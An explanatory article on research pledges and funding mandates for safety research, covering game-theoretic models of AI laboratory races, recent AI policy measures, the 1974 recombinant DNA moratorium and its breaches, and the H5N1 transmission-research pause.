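# Voluntary research pledges and government mandates for industry-funded safety research

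## What research pledges and funding mandates are, and the problem each addresses

A research pledge is a public promise by scientists or companies not to do a defined kind of research, or to do it only under stated conditions. A funding mandate is a legal duty on firms to pay for research into the harm their technology can do. In 1974, a group of biologists pledged to halt certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and regulators have long made drug and pesticide manufacturers pay for safety tests. Both ideas have returned in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers want companies to slow down and a well-known proposal would direct one third of AI research budgets to safety.

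Safety research is research meant to find, measure or reduce the harm a technology can do. For AI, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda that grew out of an international scientific conference, divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. Some work is hard to classify. For example, making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably arguably belongs in the first category, but a company would do much of that work anyway because customers like the result. Such cases need to be settled only when money depends on whether the work counts as safety research.

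### Risk that other people bear

In 2007, poorly maintained drains at Pirbright, a laboratory site in southern England, caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Governments paid for the compulsory slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party was negligent. In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) use this case to illustrate an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. Economic theory predicts that people who decide on an activity without bearing its risks will take more risk than is good for society.

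The mismatch grows with the size of the possible accident. A virologist who makes a flu strain more contagious in order to study it gets a paper and perhaps another grant, while a leak could make people ill on every continent. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a hidden subsidy, because laboratories have an implied guarantee that somebody else will pay for the damage, often a disaster agency with no say over the experiments. They propose that either compulsory liability insurance or a central risk assessor set a price for the risk, which the funder would count as part of the cost of the grant. That could work for medium-sized accidents but not for the largest, where a pledge matters most, since they concede that a global pandemic would cost more than even the companies that insure insurers could pay.

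AI companies also impose risks on outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, where much of the harm falls on the victims. For catastrophic risks, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a "hazard externality" among the leading laboratories. Each gains by reaching a more powerful system sooner, but bears only part of the added danger of a catastrophe that would ruin them all.

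This can go wrong even without selfishness. Suppose any one of twenty laboratories can run an experiment alone, and each makes an honest but imperfect guess at the danger. The experiment goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic laboratory thinks it worthwhile. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it gives even well-meaning scientists a reason to decide together.

### Findings that rivals can use

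The spillover from safety research is a benefit. A public good, as the economist Paul Samuelson described it in 1954, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep others from using. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists knowledge as a standard example, along with street lighting and clean air. If one company pays to work out how to detect a dangerous flaw in its models and publishes the method, every competitor can use it the next day without paying for the research.

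Each firm would therefore prefer that another firm pay for the research, which economists call free-riding. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research tends to have large upfront costs, before anyone knows whether it will yield anything, and concludes that the market probably supplies too little of it. A firm can prevent free-riding by keeping its findings secret, which restores some of its incentive to do the research but leaves every other laboratory's product no safer.

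The size of the shortfall in AI is less clear. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) treats AI safety as a public good but acknowledges that the incentive to free-ride depends on customers, since firms will pay for safety if buyers notice and reward it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that concern for reputation could outweigh the pressure to cut corners, and that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking. The case for a shortfall therefore rests on theory and evidence from other industries. It is strongest for research whose benefits buyers cannot see, such as work on rare disasters, and weak for ordinary reliability.

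### Two laboratories and a temptation

An example illustrates both problems. Laboratories A and B can each run a risky project. Each project is worth 3 to the laboratory that runs it and causes an expected harm of 4, split equally between A and B. Each cell below gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A goes ahead** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

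If B holds back, A gets 1 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A loses 1 if it also goes ahead and 2 if it holds back. Going ahead is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both go ahead and each loses 1, although each would have preferred that neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls the canonical coordination failure. The temptation to go ahead usually grows with the number of laboratories, because each bears a smaller share of the harm.

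If each project also does a harm of 100 to the public, no entry in the table changes, because the table includes only the laboratories' own payoffs. The harm to the public is an externality, so an agreement that suits both laboratories can still be far too lax for everyone else.

A promise to hold back changes the laboratories' behavior only if a laboratory loses something by breaking it. In this example, any loss greater than 1, in money or reputation, makes holding back the better choice whatever the other laboratory does.

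Safety research produces the same game. Suppose a study costs 3 and brings each laboratory a benefit of 2. If each laboratory pays for a study, each ends with 1; if neither does, each has 0; if only A pays, A loses 1 and B gains 2. Each figure is one higher than in the table, with "pays" in place of "holds back". A law that forces both to pay leaves both better off than if neither paid, so a laboratory may sensibly refuse to fund such work alone and still welcome a mandate that also covers its rivals.

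Not every race is a prisoner's dilemma, though. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two companies race for about nine rounds. In each round, a careful company earns 1 point against a careful rival and 0.6 against a careless one, while a careless company earns 2.4 against a careful rival and 2 against a careless one. In a single round, two careless companies therefore do better than two careful ones. The dilemma arises only when the final prize and the risk of losing everything are included. Counting the prize but not that risk, two companies that are always careful expect 59 points each, and two that are always careless expect 68. Mutual care is therefore better for both only if a careless company's chance of losing everything is above 1 − 59/68, or about 13 percent. Two companies that both estimate that chance at 5 percent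 have no reason to pledge care to each other, however much the public could lose.

A promise can also work with little enforcement. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, a game in which each side will cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. In a stag hunt, laboratories need reassurance that the others will cooperate more than they need the threat of punishment.

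Real laboratories also watch each other over years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the leader gets too far ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. In a middle range, they can sustain either racing or mutual restraint, and at high risk they can sustain restraint but not unconditional racing. Restraint in the model does not require government enforcement, but it does require firms to see each other's progress, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

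### Promises, appeals, grant conditions and laws

A self-binding pledge limits what the signers themselves will do. A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, a set of voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. The companies promised internal monitoring of their models, a team to make sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves". Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

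A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined kind of research, for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. The accord is a pledge but not a moratorium, because it does not halt any research.

An open letter asks someone else to act, so its signers can continue their own work without breaking a promise. Fudenberg and Koh mention one from 2026 in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Companies make appeals too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but proposing common limits is different from promising to keep to them even if others don't.

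A funding pause is a funder's decision to stop paying for a kind of research. The US government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Farquhar and colleagues, like many writers, call this a moratorium, but they point out that public funding rules apply only to government money and to private funders who choose to cooperate. A laboratory with other funding could therefore continue the experiments.

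A law binds even people who never agreed to it, but it need not restrict research. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires the largest AI companies to make disclosures. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the bill as a transparency requirement in July 2025. Firms can also lobby to weaken a law that would cover them. Technology industry lobbying weakened Senate Bill 53 before it became law, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

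Funding mandates are also laws, and they differ in who holds the money. A spending floor requires a firm to devote a minimum amount or share of its budget or compute (the computing power it uses to train, test and run AI systems) to safety research. The firm usually keeps control of the work. A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry that funds a stated purpose, so someone other than the firm can choose the researchers. A duty to test requires a firm to produce evidence on the safety of its own product. In AI, such proposals usually apply to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, though each bill sets its own definition of who is covered.

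The table gives the usual form of each instrument.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-binding pledge | The signers | The signers | The signers, or an auditor they choose | Reputation |
| Moratorium by agreement | Researchers who accept it | Leading scientists in the field | Colleagues, sometimes journals and funders | Standing in the field |
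| Open letter | Nobody | Its authors | Nobody | Nothing |
| Funding pause | Those the funder pays | The funder | The funder | The grant, and perhaps later ones |
| Law restricting research | Everyone in the jurisdiction whom the law covers | Legislature or regulator | Regulator and courts | Fines, loss of a license, sometimes prison |
| Spending floor | Firms above a threshold | Legislature or regulator | Regulator or outside auditor | Fines or orders to comply |
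| Levy | Firms in the industry | Legislature or regulator | The body that collects the charge | The debt plus penalties |
| Duty to test | Firms that make or sell the product | Legislature and regulator | Regulator that reviews the evidence | Fines, or no permission to sell |

A penalty in the last column does not guarantee that a mandate produces new research. Suppose a company already spends $50 million a year on making its product reliable, and a law requires it to spend $60 million on safety research. If the regulator lets the company count its existing reliability work as safety research, which is called relabelling, the company needs to spend only $10 million more. A mandate's additionality is the research that would not have happened without it, which in this case is worth at most $10 million.

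### What a pledge and a mandate lack without each other

A pledge prevents dangerous work but doesn't produce knowledge about the danger. If a field halts for two years and nobody studies the danger during that time, researchers will know little more about it at the end. A mandate funds protective work but lets the dangerous work continue, possibly faster.

Gan's model gives rough estimates for both. In it, three AI laboratories compete while AI takes over AI research. Each uses half of its compute to make models more capable and 5 percent for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one laboratory almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down only partly and the risk falls to 57 percent. A common rule that made all three almost stop would lower the risk to about 6 percent, so the lone laboratory achieves 27 percent of the reduction the rule would. Milder restraint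 by one laboratory achieves a similar share, 28 to 30 percent.

A spending floor alone is not enough either. In Gan's model, laboratories required to put 25 percent of their compute into safety move all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. If they also keep to a common pace, the risk is 4.1 percent, and most of that fall comes from the pace. Slowing down helps only because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime. When Gan sets safety learning to zero, a slower pace only prolongs the danger, so even a common rule would not include it.

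These figures describe a scenario. Gan takes the 75 percent as an input from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the top of a range. The common rule in the model binds every laboratory, which a voluntary pledge may never do. The conclusion that each measure depends on the other is easier to believe than any single percentage. Fudenberg and Koh use a different approach and reach a compatible result. They find that faster safety progress makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress does not rule out a race.

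Legislators have begun to combine funding mandates with limits on AI research. California's SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026, would set minimum spending on safety and security and limit the compute that companies may devote to AI research and development, according to Mowshowitz (2026), who endorses the bill in *RTFB*. A funding mandate could also help verify pledges, because a regulator enforcing minimum spending by inspecting how a company divides its compute would also learn whether the company had kept a promise to slow down.

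## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 and how it became a rule

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In 1974, some of the biologists who had developed the technique gave up certain experiments with it and asked all other scientists to do the same. Two years later, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, made safety rules a condition of its grants. Cook-Deegan writes in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history for a federal bioethics commission, that this is the moratorium biomedical researchers tend to think of first.

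### A phone call about a monkey virus

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying how SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumors, makes cells cancerous. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to join the virus's genes to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. She would then grow the hybrid in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria could carry cancer genes into the human population and called Berg to urge him to stop.

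Berg at first saw no real danger. But Mertz told him she would not continue the project, and that winter he suspended the work after consulting the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a much easier way to join DNA, cutting it with a single enzyme so that the ends stuck together. She used this method to make the SV40 hybrid, then sterilized it instead of putting it into bacteria.

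Berg's group lost its lead by holding back. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the new method on nonviral DNA, and by March 1973 they had hybrid plasmids multiplying in *E. coli*. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, then worked with them to copy frog genes in bacteria. Berg learned of it only afterward and was upset.

Some of the scientists now requesting plasmids planned the same kind of tumor virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Scientists who heard Boyer describe the method at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

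### What the letter asked for

The committee's answer appeared in *Science* on July 26, 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to produce toxins where they did not already have it, or that combined resistances not found together in nature.
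- **Type 2:** joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

The letter only advised caution for a third group of experiments, which joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. It warned scientists not to undertake such work "lightly" because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumor viruses. Morrow's frog experiment belonged to this group, and others like it could continue.

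The letter's eleven signers, who included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, promised to hold back from the experiments. David Baltimore, another signer, set aside polio experiments of his own. The signers also asked other scientists to hold back, but those scientists were free to refuse.

The signers admitted that they had little evidence of danger and that the halt would delay worthwhile research. They wanted the halt to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had found adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. The second condition was important because it allowed research to resume before anyone knew how dangerous it was. The letter also asked the NIH to set up a committee to oversee tests of the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the halt an approximate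 date for review.

### From a halt to graded containment

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Most were molecular biologists, about 60 came from outside the United States, and 16 were reporters who had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Watson now wanted the halt lifted whether or not there were guidelines. The discussion had stalled by the last evening, when several lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes Berg's recollection that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". The organizers wrote a statement overnight, and nearly everyone accepted it. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) names Watson, Cohen and Lederberg among those who voted against it, so at least two signers of the 1974 letter opposed the rules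 that replaced the halt.

Under the new scheme, the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, using equipment and procedures that keep organisms inside the laboratory, or biological, using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive or spread outside it. At the meeting, the participants realized that they could deliberately breed such organisms, which they expected to make the work safer by several orders of magnitude. The table summarizes the containment levels that Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

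| Level of risk | Main precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, staff access only, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Putting frog DNA into bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria or plasmids | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria |
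| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weak organisms | Extending the antibiotic resistance of a virulent human pathogen |
| Too dangerous for now | None available was good enough | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens; growing more than 10 liters of bacteria that make a harmful product |

The Asilomar conference ended the halt for most experiments but kept it for a few. Scientists could resume work with animal viruses, which the 1974 letter had asked them to defer, under moderate containment once weakened organisms were available. Work with mammalian DNA, on which the letter had only urged caution, now required the same containment.

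The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met as soon as the conference ended and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded research. Full guidelines followed in the summer of 1976. They graded physical containment from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, the kind of laboratory used for the deadliest known germs. They graded biological containment from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that at EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory, and that EK3 required confirming this safety by feeding the bacteria to animals.

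A biologist who thought the fears absurd could have ignored the letter and risked only their reputation. After 1976, the scientists' own promise was a condition of NIH grants, though not a law. A biologist with a grant had to file an agreement describing the work, use only plasmids that the NIH had certified, and answer to a safety committee at the university. The NIH went on funding the research but could withhold money from anyone who did not comply.

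### How well the halt held

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the moratorium "was universally observed". Both had helped to organize Asilomar, so they were hardly neutral, but Cook-Deegan also knew of no violation. Nobody inspected laboratories between July 1974 and February 1975, however, and the only evidence is that no breach was reported. This is fairly good evidence that no laboratory published or boasted about a forbidden experiment, since its rivals would have had every reason to object, but weaker evidence that nobody quietly tried one.

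Scientists still prepared to profit from the research during the halt. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, with Cohen and Boyer as inventors. The signers had agreed to defer only experiments, so the application did not break their pledge. Most people at Asilomar did not know about the application, but Berg did, and he worried that publicity would derail the safety discussions.

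### Four cases under the guidelines

Compliance after 1976 was less consistent and is better documented. The first known breach arose from a race to copy the insulin gene. In January 1977 the NIH committee provisionally approved a new plasmid called pBR322, but researchers were not allowed to use it until the NIH director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been at UCSF for six months, heard about the approval by telephone and began using pBR322 to copy the rat insulin gene. His colleague Peter Seeburg did the same with the rat growth hormone gene. Cook-Deegan thinks they misunderstood the difference between approval and certification.

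The group's later conduct is harder to excuse. Ullrich learned on February 4 that the NIH had not certified the plasmid, but he kept working with the bacteria and confirmed on March 2 that he had the insulin gene. He destroyed the bacteria on March 19. The group then repeated the experiment with a plasmid that the NIH certified on April 18, and on May 23 the laboratory's leaders announced their success to the press without mentioning the breach. A reporter for *Science* revealed the breach at the end of September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group could have finished so quickly under the rules. UCSF and the NIH investigated and took no further action. Years later, a federal judge in a patent case relied on facts that both investigations had missed. That ruling was under appeal when Cook-Deegan wrote.

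The experiment was not dangerous. Tests completed that May found that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems available, and the NIH certified it in July. But the breach had stayed out of public view for about seven months, roughly as long as the moratorium had lasted. Yi quotes an observer in Boyer's laboratory who found that among the young scientists in the race "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

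In December 1977 the NIH withheld Harvard scientist Charles Thomas's money for recombinant DNA work because he had missed a November 15 deadline for filing the required agreement (Dahl 1977, *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form*). Thomas sat on the committee that had drafted the guidelines, but he openly disliked them and called the dangers "purely hypothetical" (Takeshita, *Faculty, Students Advise NIH On New Gene Research Rules*). A graduate student had separately accused him of doing P3 experiments in a P2 laboratory. Two investigations found no unsafe practice, and the NIH lifted the restriction on his $112,000 grant (Hays, *NIH Restores Funding to Former Harvard Scientist*). For about five months Thomas could not spend the grant on gene splicing, though he could still spend it on other research.

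Cook-Deegan counts only two real violations, in San Francisco and in the Cline case below, but there was at least one more. In August 1980 Samuel Ian Kennedy, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, admitted that he had accidentally cloned the wrong virus, contrary to the guidelines. The university suspended him for a day. The Michigan Daily's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* (1980) links the end of the suspension to his laboratory being secured after someone stole a bottle of rabies vaccine virus from it, so the theft may have been a bigger reason for the suspension than the cloning.

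Martin Cline's breach was deliberate. In July 1980 he, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), put recombinant DNA into the bone marrow cells of two patients with the blood disease thalassemia, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had told the patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA. The day after he finished in Italy, UCLA's ethics board rejected his proposal for such treatment. When an NIH ethicist heard rumors and called him, he denied them. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October.

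Cline resigned as head of his department, and the NIH ended several of his grants early. For three years he also had to attach the investigators' report to applications for NIH money and to proposals for work with recombinant DNA or human subjects. These penalties were far heavier than any in the other cases, but they don't show how severely the NIH would have punished a breach of the DNA rules alone, because Cline had also broken the rules that protect human subjects. Cook-Deegan considers that a much more serious offense.

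Rumors and reporters, not routine NIH inspections, exposed the San Francisco breach and Cline's. A student's accusation and an environmental group's request for public records revealed the Harvard case. The NIH office in charge of the rules admitted that it was badly understaffed. The condition on grants gave the NIH a strong penalty, but the agency depended on other people to report violations.

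### Why most scientists went along

Several features of this case clearly made compliance easier. The field was so small that a meeting of 150 people could include most of those whose opinion mattered to a molecular biologist, and the signers of the letter were among the most eminent of them. Many scientists were also sincerely worried at first. Cook-Deegan writes that they later came to see that a scandal could turn the public against the whole field.

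The NIH and the National Science Foundation supplied most of the funds for the research, according to LeRoy Walters's foreword to the memoir by Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time. One set of rules could therefore reach most university laboratories in the country. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest in having the agency that promoted the research also police it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, accepts that there are good theoretical reasons to separate the two jobs but thinks the arrangement worked reasonably well.

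The halt was short, and everyone knew roughly when it would come up for review. Scientists will wait a few months more readily than they will accept a permanent limit on their work, and Cook-Deegan suspects that stricter or less flexible rules would have led to more breaches. Walters thinks the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was the lack of a clear process for revising them, which made a proposal to relax a rule look almost like a violation. The NIH did not begin to relax the guidelines until late 1978, but most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated by 1995.

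Legislators put pressure on scientists to comply. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for three months. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. One would have imposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment, and another would have created a national commission with a majority of nonscientists. None became law, partly because scientists lobbied hard against them. The bills came too late to explain why biologists observed the halt in 1974, but they gave scientists a good reason to follow the NIH's milder rules afterward. They also gave anyone who broke the rules a reason to keep quiet. Cook-Deegan argues that Congress might have passed a stricter law if news of the San Francisco breach had come out in the spring of 1977.

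Private companies were the main gap in the guidelines, which covered them only if they volunteered. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, and the drug maker Eli Lilly did volunteer, submitting proposals to the NIH committee for review. Cohen also said that Stanford intended to require companies that licensed its patent to follow the guidelines, although Yi sees little evidence that patents effectively regulated anything.

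Genentech also found a way around the rules. Copying the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, so Boyer arranged for chemists to build an artificial version, which the guidelines did not cover. The rules on animal DNA addressed the danger that a natural fragment might carry unknown viral genes. The artificial gene avoided this danger because it contained only what the chemists had put in it. In September 1978 Genentech scientists and their collaborators put the artificial gene into bacteria to make insulin.

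### Criticisms of the moratorium

Watson soon regretted his signature and called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Walters replies that nobody in 1973 or 1975 could reliably estimate the danger, and he estimates that Asilomar and the NIH rules together delayed research by two or three years at most. That delay was modest for a precaution against an unknown risk, but not trivial in a field that would produce new medicines.

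Fredrickson complains in his preface that the containment rules limited research so severely that they also held up experiments to find out how great the risks were. The Asilomar organizers had seen part of this problem. In their statement, they gave high priority to studying whether laboratory bacteria survive outside, and warned that the biologists who made recombinant DNA did not usually do such work. Rules meant to last until the danger is better understood should not make the necessary tests too hard to carry out.

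Other critics objected that scientists had kept the decision to themselves. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but left him out. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told the scientists that weighing risks against benefits was "a social decision". Berg and Singer answer that they left out ethics on purpose, because time was short and applications such as genetically engineering people were still remote. The NIH later brought more nonscientists onto its committee. In Cambridge, a review board of residents, including a nun and a community activist, heard more than 100 hours of testimony. On the board's advice, the city essentially adopted the NIH guidelines as local law.

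The Cambridge result suggests that the scientists' safety rules were not badly skewed in their own favor. It is a weaker answer to Signer, who said on television in 1977 that the real issue was whether to do the research at all. A more public process might also have revealed the Stanford patent before the participants at Asilomar voted.

The organizers also excluded military uses of the technique from discussion, as Baltimore announced at the opening session. Containment offers little protection against such uses, because airlocks and weakened bacteria guard against accidents but do nothing to stop a government from deliberately making and releasing a dangerous organism. The best defense of the exclusion is that the danger was slow to appear, though Asilomar was not the reason. Baltimore later said that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones, and Grace,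 who reports this, concluded in 2015 that recombinant DNA did not seem to have made biological warfare much more dangerous.

Most of the recombinant DNA experiments were probably safe all along. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of them without any documented harm to public health, and that those who had seen no risk were right. Biologists also discovered that species exchange genes in nature, and that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so bacteria that pick up such a gene usually cannot use it. Containment does not seem to fully explain the clean record, because no harm followed when the NIH rapidly relaxed its rules in the early 1980s.

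This reassurance applies mainly to ordinary gene splicing, and much less to experiments with the most dangerous pathogens. Asilomar left those experiments on its deferred list, and they later led to a pause on flu research.

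## Pauses on flu experiments and on editing human embryos

The 1974 halt came before most laboratories had the technique. Flu researchers announced their halt in 2012, after two laboratories had made the viruses that worried people. The halt on editing human embryos is a shared understanding that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. It has no single starting date or list of signers. Scientists have restated it several times, and one scientist broke it.

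### Bird flu that spread between ferrets

In the early 2000s the bird flu virus H5N1 killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, two laboratories wanted to learn which genetic changes would let the virus spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for those changes in wild viruses. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. The timeline in *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* lists the US government as the funder of both.

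Both groups used ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Fouchier's group gave the virus three mutations, infected a ferret with it, and passed it from ferret to ferret ten times so that it could adapt. By the end it could travel through the air to healthy ferrets in neighboring cages. Kawaoka's group took the protein that H5N1 uses to attach to cells, gave it four mutations and built it into the flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic. This hybrid also spread through the air. The ferrets that caught either virus this way survived, so nobody knew how deadly the viruses would be in people.

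Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*). He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals remove the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, no journal had ever withheld submitted, publicly funded results for such a reason.

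### Sixty days that became a year

On January 20, 2012, 39 researchers promised in *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) to stop this research for 60 days. The signers included members of both groups and other flu researchers from around the world. The pledge was not entirely the researchers' own initiative. *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, names Paul Keim, the chair of the advisory board, among those who had promoted the idea.

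The pause covered only two kinds of work, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The signers agreed to do no research leading to H5N1 viruses "that are more transmissible in mammals", and no experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They could continue other H5N1 research, work with any other virus, and publish. The advisory board changed its mind after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full during the pause.

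No breach came to light. Compliance was probably easy at first, because both groups already had their main results and 60 days is a short time in a high-containment laboratory. The signers then extended the pause, but by October 2012 some of them wanted to end it. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and that others were close.

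The pause's weakness was that nobody could test whether its conditions had been met. The signers had stopped "to find the best solutions for opportunities and challenges" arising from the work. Countries did not even agree on the level of containment it required. A Dutch commission told its government that Fouchier's existing laboratory, which had the second-highest safety level, was still adequate. Canada's public health agency put H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people in the highest risk group, which requires the highest level.

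In January 2013 the original 39 signers and one more scientist declared the pause over. In their letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, they accepted that rules would differ between countries and asked scientists in countries whose governments had not yet decided, including the United States, to keep waiting. They admitted that the research was risky but argued that the benefits outweighed the risks because a virus able to spread among mammals might arise in nature anyway.

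This argument is incomplete. A natural danger makes the research worthwhile only if knowing the mutations helps officials prepare, by spotting a dangerous strain earlier or choosing a better vaccine, and only if that help outweighs the added chance of a leak. The signers had a fair point that the pause delayed information that might have been useful in an outbreak. But the benefits were weighed against the risks by the same people who wanted to do the experiments.

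### The US government takes over

On October 17, 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories involving other germs, the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a germ new or stronger abilities. Hank Greely, a law professor who compared several research halts in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, pointed out that the government imposed this halt and the researchers did not volunteer it. The table compares the 2012 pledge with the federal measures that followed.

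| Measure | What it stopped or controlled | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause, January 2012 to January 2013 | Making H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, and work with the ferret viruses | Scientists who had not signed, and all other viruses |
| Funding pause, October 2014 to December 2017 | Federal money for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals | Other germs, and work paid for by others |
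| Review system, from December 2017 | Federal money for making potential pandemic germs more dangerous, which now needed an extra review | Projects that funding officials did not send for review, and work paid for by others |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research on any infectious agent or toxin | Work paid for by others |
| Policy of July 2026 | Federal money for research with any of seven dangerous outcomes | Laboratories without federal money, and most purely computational work |

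A funding pause depends on officials recognizing the research it covers. In mid-2016 a committee of scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had to decide whether coronavirus experiments planned at the Wuhan Institute of Virology came under the pause. Its members had doubts but let the work go ahead without deeper checks, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group, but it bases its account on the officials' own emails. The agency was informally judging whether a project it funded was too risky to fund, the same conflict of interest that Chargaff saw in the 1970s, though the case does not show that the experiments were dangerous.

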